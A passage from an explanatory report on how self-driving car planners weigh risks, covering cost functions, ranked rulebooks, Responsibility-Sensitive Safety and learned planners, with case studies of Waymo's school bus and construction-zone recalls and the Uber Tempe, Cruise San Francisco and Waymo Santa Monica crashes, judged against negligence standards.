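With the penalty fixed at 10, a change in the prediction software that raises *q* from 20% to 80% is enough to send the car past the bus. An engineer who reviewed only the weights would see no change. An error about the children could also send the car past. If the software put the probability of harm at 0.0001, the weighted risk of passing would be only 1, and the car would go even with no penalty for blocking.

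Weights imply exchange rates, which are easier to judge than the weights themselves. In this example, the engineers treated 1,000 blocked buses as equal to one serious harm to a child. Few people would agree to that if asked directly, but a penalty of 10 looks harmless in a long list of penalties.

Adding up costs in this way also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cost of 10,000 as equal to a certain cost of 10, though most people would not regard a dead child and a small delay as interchangeable. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) notes that expected values can hide rare, severe outcomes and discusses other measures. One of them, Conditional Value at Risk, is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. In the bus example, the worst 1% of outcomes have an average cost of 1,000 for passing and 15 for waiting, so a planner using this measure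 would wait. A related measure, Value at Risk, is the level that the cost stays below in, say, 99% of cases. For passing the bus, that level is zero, because 99.9% of passings do no harm. An evaluator therefore has to ask which risk measure the planner uses, as well as which weights.

### Putting the rules in order

A planner can rank its rules instead of adding everything up, so that a lower rule counts only when the higher ones don't decide the choice. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a method of this kind that they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv.

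Each rule in a rulebook gives a path a violation score, which is zero if the path complies and rises with the seriousness of the breach. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. For hitting people, Censi and colleagues suggested the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision will still brake to soften it.

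To compare two paths, the planner starts with the most important rule. If one path violates it less, the planner prefers that path, however badly it violates the less important rules. If both paths violate it equally, the planner moves down a level. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also allows several rules to share a level, and then the planner compares the worst violation on each path. A rulebook can also leave the order of two rules open, and then the planner can't rank some pairs of paths until someone decides which rule matters more.

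In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle but could avoid it by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses it. They then add an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. If the rulebook ranks avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault above avoiding other crashes, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. The order of the rules is a moral and legal choice, and Censi and colleagues thought national regulations should ideally set it after public discussion.

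For the school bus, the engineers could rank "stay stopped while the bus's red lights are flashing" above "don't block a bus", which amounts to an absolute ban on passing. The car would then stay stopped even if the penalty for blocking rose from 10 to 10 million, or if the car mistakenly estimated that it was in the way. The ban would completely remove the fault in the invented example, provided that the car detected the lights.

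The ban on passing the bus would fail when a police officer waved the car past. The car would stay where it was, holding up traffic and perhaps an ambulance. A bus that had broken down with its lights stuck on would trap the car in the same way. Engineers can add a rule about obeying officers, but it has to rank above the ban to have any effect here. Censi and colleagues showed that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook leaves all the existing preferences intact, while inserting one higher up may overturn some of them. The software would also have to tell an officer from a parent waving to a child, and work out whether the officer was waving at this car or the one behind it.

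Each exception found in this way leads to another rule, and nobody has a full list of exceptions. A person doesn't need one here, because someone who understands that the ban protects children as they cross can infer that an officer standing in the road has probably checked for them. Ordinary street situations like this are the strongest argument for wanting a car to reason.

Strict ranking also handles probability badly. Every path carries some risk of a collision, so a planner that ranked minimising that risk above everything else would accept any delay to reduce it by one in a billion, and might never set off. Wongpiromsarn's version gives each rule a threshold of acceptable risk. All paths below the threshold count as equally good under that rule, and the planner uses lower-ranked rules to choose among them. She tested it on a simulated motorway merge, with rules on collisions, braking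 forced on the car behind, following distance and comfort.

A threshold can reintroduce the earlier problem. If the engineers accept a risk of up to 0.002 of hitting a child, then passing the bus, at a risk of 0.001, is acceptable, and the rule against blocking buses determines what the car does. A ban on passing avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the estimated risk.

### Keeping a safe distance

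Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. They did not promise that the car would never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the vehicle beside it swerves into it.

The rules formalise five pieces of common sense: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others haven't given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rule about hitting someone from behind gives a minimum following distance:

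d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ the speed of the front car, and *t* the time the rear car needs to respond. The formula covers the worst case. The rear car may accelerate at rate *a* during the response time, so the first two terms give the distance it travels in that time, and the third uses the higher speed it has reached by the end. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. Meanwhile the front car brakes at a rate of up to *B*, and the last term is the distance it covers before stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

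Two cars are travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. If *a* is 2, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance between them is about 22 metres with a response time of half a second and about 45 metres with a response time of one and a half seconds.

The proof that this works is fairly simple. Two cars can't collide while the distance between them is safe, so any crash must come after that distance becomes unsafe. If the rear car responds as required from that moment, it has just enough room to stop. Either the distance becomes safe again or the car comes to rest, and the same argument then applies again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the aim as rules that, if followed, guarantee collision avoidance "as a mathematical theorem".

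The theorem holds only if its assumptions do, so a front car that brakes harder than *B* can still cause a crash. Engineers could guard against this by making *B* very large, but then they would have to treat every car ahead as if it might stop instantly. In the example above, the minimum distance would rise to about 33 metres, and other drivers would keep pulling into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values because they determine the tradeoff between caution and traffic flow.

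Researchers still use the approach. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses it to sort situations into safe and dangerous ones, and treats two vehicles as in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. The rules can be used to check any planner, since they concern what the car does and not how the software chose it.

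A following distance doesn't help the car decide whether to wait for a school bus, though. A car could keep a safe distance from everything it had detected and still drive past an extended stop arm. The rule on limited visibility should at least make it slow down in case a child steps out from behind the bus.

### Learning from driving data

A planner can also learn its choices from examples or by trial and error. In imitation learning, engineers train a neural network to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a high score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed learning the long-term value of each action a driving instructor might name, such as overtaking the car on the left.

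A learned planner makes tradeoffs too, but nobody has written them down. They are spread over millions or billions of numerical settings, none of which represents the importance of a child or a bus. Training on human driving also passes on human faults. Waymo's chief safety officer said that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A network that copied those drivers without correction would learn some illegal passing along with the good driving. If the score used in reinforcement learning leaves something out, that training does nothing to make the network learn it.

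An evaluator can estimate how the car weighs one risk against another from its behaviour in a simulator. The evaluator varies a single fact, such as a child's distance from the kerb or the length of the queue behind the car, and records the point at which the car's choice changes. The results apply to scenes like those in the test, but are much less informative about scenes with several unusual features at once.

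Developers can combine the methods, for instance by letting a learned model propose paths and a set of rules reject the dangerous ones. Censi and colleagues suggested learning details such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, so that a car fits in with local driving, while giving fixed safety rules the highest priority. Some newer systems also include models that reason in words. Their value depends on how well they handle new situations.

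### Slowing down to see more

A good driver sometimes acts to find something out. For example, they edge forward at a blind junction, or slow down when they can't tell whether a bus is letting children off.

In the bus example, suppose that glare makes the bus's lights hard to read, and the software estimates a 40% chance that they are flashing. As before, passing carries a penalty of 10 if they are flashing, and waiting carries a penalty of 5. If they aren't flashing, passing carries no penalty, but the penalty for waiting is still 5. The average penalty is 4 for passing and 5 for waiting, so a planner that considers only these two options will pass.

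Suppose the car instead slows down for two seconds, for a penalty of 1, until it has a clear view. If the lights are flashing, it waits, which adds a penalty of 5. If they aren't, it drives on with no further penalty. The average penalty is 0.4 × 5 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the average for passing at once. But the planner will find this option only if its calculation includes what the car could learn by slowing down.

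Doing this fully would take an enormous amount of computation, and the planner may have only a tenth of a second. If it considers five manoeuvres for its own car and three possible actions for each of four other road users, there are 5 × 3⁴ = 405 combinations for a single step and about 11 trillion sequences over five steps. For each sequence, the planner would have to work out what the sensors would detect along the way and how that would alter its probabilities.

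Real planners therefore take shortcuts. They look only a few seconds ahead, consider a limited set of manoeuvres, or ignore unlikely behaviour by others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' instructor-like actions keep the number of paths to examine below 10,000 at any moment, however far ahead the car plans. Wongpiromsarn's ranked rules face a similar problem, and she writes that exact solutions are generally infeasible with limited computing resources. Her algorithm returns the best plan found so far, with a limit on how far that plan can be from the best possible one.

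A fixed precaution requires less computation. Engineers can program the car to slow down whenever a parked vehicle blocks its view near a school, so the car doesn't have to compute what it might learn. This works well in places the engineers have thought of. Elsewhere, the car may not have enough computing time to work out that it should slow down.

### The school bus recall

The school bus fault of autumn 2025 closely resembles the invented example. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall filing, 25E084, that it changed its prediction software in a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, the system began to treat cars stopping for school buses as being in the way, which corresponds to a rise in *q* in the example.

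The earliest case Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus's stop arm had retracted. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in school bus passings. The company sent a correction to its cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December its safety board decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November.

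According to the filing, the remedy was new software that no longer puts moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Changing this priority was a better repair than correcting only the prediction, which would have left the car liable to make the same mistake the next time it really was in a bus's way. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which the filing doesn't describe.

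Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. On 20 November, a lawyer for the Austin school district wrote that they had done so five times since Waymo's letter of 5 November (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Some of those cars may not yet have had the update. By late January the district had documented 23 illegal passings, and a spokesperson said they had continued after the December recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

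NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A recall query examines whether a remedy worked, and this one covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents, most of which happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quoted Waymo as saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

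The query is consistent with the fix having reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted almost a year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped sharply. Waymo's statement, which covers the start of a new school year, suggests that it has dropped, though a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a witness. The later incidents show that either the new priorities did not always take effect or the cars had other faults as well.

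Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, thinks the filing never properly explained the problem. The filing describes cars that yielded and then moved off, but he points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. He speculates that Waymo had switched to end-to-end machine learning, which he expects to do well in normal driving but to be hard to correct in unusual cases. The filing neither confirms nor rules this out.

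He is right that the filing covers only part of what happened. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, but by the time of the recall Texas officials had documented at least 19 cases of its cars passing school buses in Austin alone. Some cars did behave as Waymo described, though. In the incident that led to NHTSA's first investigation, in October 2025, the agency found that the car had stopped, then driven around the front of the bus and past its stop arm while students were getting off.

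### The construction zone recall

Waymo's cars later made a different mistake on freeways. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of them drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the system wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

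Either explanation could apply to a planner. If its cost function penalizes staying close to a slow or stopped vehicle heavily and passing between cones only lightly, the planner will score a gap in the cones as a good way out. Alternatively, the software may detect each cone but not that together they close a lane, and so classify the gap as open road.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down in this way is the kind of fixed precaution described earlier, and it protects workers even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Its cars began to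 return to freeways on 25 June, before California's November ban.

Both recalls concern Waymo's fifth-generation system. The sixth generation began running without drivers in February 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* (2026). An evaluator should find out how much planning software the two generations share before assuming that the newer cars have either the faults or the repairs.

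### Reasoning, weights or perception?

If Waymo's account of the bus fault is correct, a bad prediction triggered the fault and the wrong priority allowed it to happen. The cars had already recognised the bus and begun to yield, so poor perception doesn't explain those cases.

They also show a lack of reasoning in the ordinary sense. As Koopman notes, a school bus with its lights flashing won't move until it has closed its door and switched them off, so there is no need to get out of its way. A driver can work that out from what the lights are for, but the software apparently had the relevant information and still did not infer it.

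The school bus case gives limited support to people who want cars to reason. A stopped school bus is a familiar sight, and a single rule is enough to supply the conclusion the car missed. The case shows that a software change can make a car handle a common situation badly, which is a different concern from how it handles situations nobody foresaw. The case is also a problem for people who rely on the crash record, because the fault caused no collisions and a crash count would have missed it. Waymo's monitoring and the cameras on the buses caught it.

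The incidents after the fix may well have had other causes. Waymo told an Austin television station that it had been collecting data with the school district on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests that it suspected a perception problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a passing in January 2026 in which the car stopped and went on only after a remote helper wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. A planner that weighed risks perfectly would have made the same mistake with that information.

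In the Phoenix freeway events, the evidence suggests that perception failed, since Waymo says the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area events, the company's "and/or" leaves open whether the fault lay in recognition, priorities or both. Because the remedy changed both, its success would not settle the question.

Engineers with the car's logs could separate these explanations by replaying an incident. They would first correct what the car detected and run the planner again. If the car now made the right choice, the error was in perception. If not, they would correct the predictions as well. If the planner still chose wrongly, it would have bad weights or a missing rule. To find out whether it could reason without a rule, they would have to change the scene to one that no rule covered, such as an officer waving the car on.

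Outsiders rarely find out how a self-driving car weighs one risk against another. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA asked the company for video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions of what others would do. It also asked Waymo to explain each decision that led to a collision or a possible traffic violation. The public version of Waymo's reply includes the regulator's questions but leaves the answers blank.

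## Judging whether a particular choice was reasonable

A full account of how a car reached a decision doesn't show whether the decision was good. Courts and investigators usually ask whether it was reasonable given what the driver could have known at the time. The outcome alone isn't enough to judge by. A driver can do everything right and still hit someone, and Waymo's cars chose badly when they drove past stopped school buses, even though they hurt nobody.

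With software, an evaluator has to judge both what the car did in the last second or two and what its engineers decided months earlier. Unlike one driver's mistake, a design that makes a car brake late affects every car in the fleet.

### Three tests of a reasonable choice

The best-known formula for negligence comes from an American case about a barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that an owner must take a precaution when

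B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a car slows from 17 to 10 mph for 100 metres past a school, which adds about nine seconds to the trip. If a passenger's time is worth $30 an hour, the delay costs about 8 cents. If hitting a child does $1 million of harm on average, the engineers should make the car slow down if this prevents at least one collision in every 13 million passes.

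The formula suits software quite well, because engineers decide in advance and have time to do the calculation. A planner's cost function makes a similar calculation. But P is often a guess, and a bad guess can reverse the answer. The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together, although in this example the passenger saves the nine seconds and the child bears the risk. It can only assess precautions that somebody has thought of.

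British law compares a driver with an imagined competent and careful one. Driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of that person, and courts take account of anything the actual driver knew. Learners must meet the same standard as experienced drivers, as the Court of Appeal held in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971).

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this idea to software. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles between June and September 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

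The Act applies the standard to a vehicle's general level of safety, but an evaluator can also ask whether a careful and competent driver would have made a particular choice. The question covers foresight as well as reaction, since a careful driver slows down before anything goes wrong. Sensible people can disagree about what such a driver would do. The model driver in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping on motorways, takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but these figures describe only the reaction. A human standard may also be too lenient for a machine that can look in every direction at once.

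Waymo compares its cars with a computer model of a driver who is sober, alert and always looking at the danger. Its researchers have published one such model, NIEON (non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict). In work led by Johan Engström, the model driver begins with an expectation, for example that the car ahead will stay in its lane. As evidence against that expectation builds up, the driver becomes surprised and responds, and does so sooner when the evidence builds up faster. The researchers fitted the response timing to recordings of people in real crashes and near-crashes. A simulation then calculates whether the model driver would have avoided the collision and, if not, the impact speed.

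This is a demanding test of reactions, because no real person is always attentive. In 2022, Waymo researchers led by John Scanlon ran the model through reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona. When the model drove the vehicle that had to respond to someone else's mistake, it avoided 62.5% of the crashes, compared with 75% for Waymo's software. But the simulation begins when the conflict does, so it can't show whether a better driver would already have been going more slowly.

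### Tempe, 2018: emergency braking and false alarms

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends changes but does not regulate, published a detailed reconstruction of the crash.

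The NTSB found that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. At the SUV's speed of 44 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would have needed less than 200 feet to stop. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would continue across the road. It did not predict that she would be fully in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

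NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber designed its system to wait one second before acting if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, or about 7 metres per second squared. During that second, the system checked that the hazard was real, or the operator took over. Uber said it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. If the hazard was still there after that second, but the hardest braking the system allowed could not prevent the crash, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

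The lost second mattered a great deal. When the delay began, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph and had roughly 22 metres to go. If it had immediately braked at 0.71 g, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. Police estimated that it could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would just about have stopped it. These figures slightly overstate what braking could have done, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber had also limited how abruptly they could do so, but the difference is still large. In a 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft estimated that a struck pedestrian's average risk of death was 10% at 23 mph and 50% at 42 mph.

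Under the negligence formula, the burden of braking at once was the harm that false alarms would do. That harm was plausible, since the NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended Uber's. The list doesn't show how many followed needless braking. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and it reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests that braking at once would have been a small burden, although by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop and had also improved the software in other ways.

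The NTSB was more forgiving of the delay than of the policy of not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable. It accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable in a system still under development. In this crash, however, the delay contributed more to the severity, because only 0.2 seconds remained when it ended, and hard braking in that time would have taken about 3 mph off the impact speed. As a general policy, withholding hard braking is harder to defend than the delay, because a hazard still detected after a second of checking is less likely to be a false alarm.

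A careful driver who saw an object moving across the road would have slowed down much earlier, even without knowing whether it was a cyclist or a pedestrian. Uber's vehicles had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB reports that operators had occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk. The designers therefore had good reason to plan for such crossings. When Uber replayed the sensor data through later software that kept each object's history, the system began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

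Uber's best defence is that it had put an operator in the car to deal with emergencies. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also cites Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight. The system didn't alert her when it began to delay braking, and Uber had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. A delay that depends on a human backup is reasonable only if the backup works, and a driverless car has nobody behind the wheel to take over.

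### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed these events for the lawyers Cruise hired to investigate. It found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to get out of traffic after a side impact. The software briefly detected the woman's legs in the view of one of the car's cameras, but it did not identify or track them as part of a person.

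The first collision is easier to excuse than the second, because the car had very little time to react once she was in its lane. But Koopman has argued that driverless cars should respond to trouble developing nearby. A careful driver who saw a person still in the crosswalk, with another car heading for her, might have slowed down before either car hit her.

Pulling over is much harder to justify. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. But the relevant probability is the chance that someone is under the car when it has just hit a pedestrian. Even if that chance were only one in 100, and the harm from dragging someone came to $1 million, the expected harm from moving would be $10,000, whereas staying put would block a lane for a while.

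Exponent reached the same conclusion by considering a human driver. It thought an attentive person would have known that the car had hit something and would have found out what before driving on. A driver model like Waymo's wouldn't help here, because it compares only how drivers respond before an impact.

This crash is a good example for people who want cars to reason. A person who sees a pedestrian fall in front of the car and disappear can work out that she is probably under it. Cruise's remedy was to have the updated car stay where it was after a collision of this kind, which did not require the software to make that inference. This rule still depends on the software classifying the collision correctly, which it failed to do in San Francisco.

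Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Anyone who judged the car from those reports would have considered only its braking, which was easier to defend than the dragging.

### Santa Monica, 2026: quick reactions and foresight

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that she suddenly emerged from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that the girl had minor injuries and that fire department responders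 checked her and let her go.

NHTSA opened an investigation into the wider question of whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to a school at drop-off time (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

Video gave investigators a more exact account. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned the corner. It was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, and the collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

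A simple calculation helps separate how fast the car reacted from how fast it was going. Let *v* be the speed when the child comes into view, *D* the distance to her, *t* the time before braking starts, and *b* the rate of braking. The speed at impact, *u*, is then given by

u² = v² − 2b(D − vt)

If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time. If *vt* is greater than *D*, the car reaches her before it starts to brake.

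If the car braked at a steady 7 metres per second squared on the dry road and hit the girl at 6 mph, it would have needed 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph. If it also took half a second to respond, it travelled 3.8 metres before braking, so the girl was about 7.4 metres away when she came into view. A human who braked equally hard and hit her at 14 mph would have started braking about 0.8 seconds after she appeared, 0.3 seconds later than the car.

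The table keeps the distance at 7.4 metres and changes the approach speed. Its last column uses the UN model's 1.15 seconds, which regulators chose for motorways.

| Speed when the child appears | Car, braking after 0.5 s | Attentive human, braking after 0.8 s | UN model driver, braking after 1.15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 17 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.8 m short | Hits her at 9 mph | Hits her at 15 mph |
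| 10 mph | Stops 3.7 m short | Stops 2.4 m short | Stops 0.8 m short |

At 17 mph, the car's quick reaction made a difference. Waymo's post doesn't explain its model or give the inputs, but the 14 mph figure is plausible, and a human driver who reacted slightly more slowly would have hit her without braking.

At 10 mph, even the slowest of the three drivers would have stopped in time. The car itself needed to be going only a little slower than it was. At 15 mph it would have stopped in time whatever its response time, because the braking that slowed it from 17 mph to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it from 15 mph. With steady braking, the distance needed is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, while 15² is only 225. This assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance.

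*NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, from the local news site Santa Monica Next, suggests that the car had probably broken the speed limit moments earlier, because the school zone's limit is 15 mph and Waymo gave the car's speed as about 17. The car may have been speeding in the zone, but those two figures don't prove it. On the assumptions above, the car had travelled nearly 5 metres beyond the 15 mph zone when the girl appeared. It was already pulling away from a junction, and gentle acceleration over that distance would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph. Only a record of its speed along the street would show whether it broke the limit.

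Keeping to the limit wouldn't prove that the car was driving carefully enough, either. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers near schools should expect children to step out suddenly, and should choose a speed that suits the conditions. A queue of cars outside a school at half past eight is an obvious place for a child to get out. Many human drivers would still have gone past at 20 mph or more, though a careful one might have chosen 17. The argument for going slower is that the car was empty, so only the traffic behind it would have been delayed.

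To apply the negligence formula properly, an evaluator would need to know how often children run out in front of Waymo's cars near schools. NHTSA asked the company how many times each car had passed through a school zone and how the software detects groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply omits these answers too. The copy of the federal crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) is little help in judging foresight, because it lists the speed as 6 mph and omits the 17 mph approach. It does confirm that the car was within its operating domain, so Waymo had judged the software ready for that street.

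Neither agency has published final findings. NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and in November 2026 The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation without reporting an outcome. On the evidence so far, the car reacted better than a good human driver would have, but Waymo has not shown that the car approached the school carefully enough.

### Forced choices and everyday risks

Public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has often concerned a much rarer kind of decision. In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram that will hit five people unless he steers it onto a track where it will hit one. Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the puzzle and named it the trolley problem. For driverless cars, the question is whom the software should choose to hit when it can't avoid hitting somebody. The Moral Machine, an online experiment by Edmond Awad and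 colleagues (2018), collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas. People generally preferred to spare more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

A German government ethics commission had already rejected part of that approach in 2017. Its rules put human life ahead of animals and property but forbid choosing between people based on age, sex or other personal features. They allow programming that reduces the number of injuries in general, but not the sacrifice of people who had no part in creating the risk. The commission also thought nobody could standardise decisions in true life-or-death dilemmas in advance. Germany added the ban on weighing people by personal features to its road traffic law in 2021.

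Several philosophers think this debate focuses on the wrong cases. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2016) objected that in the trolley problem the outcome of each choice is given, whereas a car has only probabilities. Johannes Himmelreich (2018) argued that ordinary situations matter more, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. Geoff Keeling (2020) defended trolley cases as a way to find out which moral principles should count, even if no car ever meets one. But the crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica didn't involve a choice between victims. Braking earlier, staying put or driving more slowly would have protected the person in danger without sacrificing anyone else.

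Cars shift small risks from one person to another all the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet overtakes cyclists 10 million times a year and hits three cyclists and one oncoming car. If engineers move the cars' path 30 centimetres further from the cyclists, the fleet hits one cyclist and four oncoming cars. Total collisions rise from four to five, but the change may still be right because cyclists are far more likely to be badly hurt than people inside a car. The engineers would have to compare the injuries and consider who had created the risk, even though no single overtaking manoeuvre would look like a moral dilemma.

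## Testing the car on situations it has not met

Evaluators test a car to find its bad choices before they cause a crash. For familiar situations, this mostly takes patience. Unfamiliar situations are harder to test because people who write a test can include only what they have thought of, and a developer who has seen the test can train the car to pass it. A good score is then weak evidence of how the car will handle a situation nobody thought of. How serious this problem is depends on what makes a situation unfamiliar.

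### Rare objects, rare combinations and changed rules

A single rare object can make a situation new to the car, such as a sofa in the road or the nine-foot load that stuck out of a truck near Rodney Brooks's house. The car has to detect that something solid is there and keep clear of it, but doesn't have to know what it is. Slowing down usually gives the car enough time. Testers can check this by putting objects in the road that don't appear in the training data, though they need access to the data, or the developer's word, to know which objects those are.

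Other situations consist of ordinary things in a rare combination. Suppose a scene can have or lack each of 20 features, such as rain, a cyclist, a dead traffic signal or a lorry blocking the view. That makes 2²⁰ possible scenes, or just over a million. Fewer than a dozen well-chosen scenes can cover every pair of features, but a crash may require three or four things to happen in a certain order within a second or two.

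Situations in which someone has suspended a traffic rule are harder still, as when an officer waves traffic through a red light. The car may detect and recognise everything, yet its usual response is wrong. It has to work out who may change the rule, whom the change applies to and when it ends.

People find some of these cases puzzling too. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, describes the rolling roadblocks of the California Highway Patrol. A patrol car joins the freeway with its lights on and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to make room for clearing debris or a crash. Hogan did not understand the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind because the officer probably did not want to be passed. A Waymo car in the same position tried to overtake. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police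 blocked that too, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

### The officer who went out of sight

Waymo's recall over police hand signals involved both a changed rule and a rare combination of circumstances. On 19 November 2026 the company filed two recalls with NHTSA, one about closed freeway lanes and the other (26E087) about intersections where a person directs traffic. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers took to be the entire fleet.

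The second filing describes a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it halted completely at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. According to AutoSpies' retelling of the filing, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

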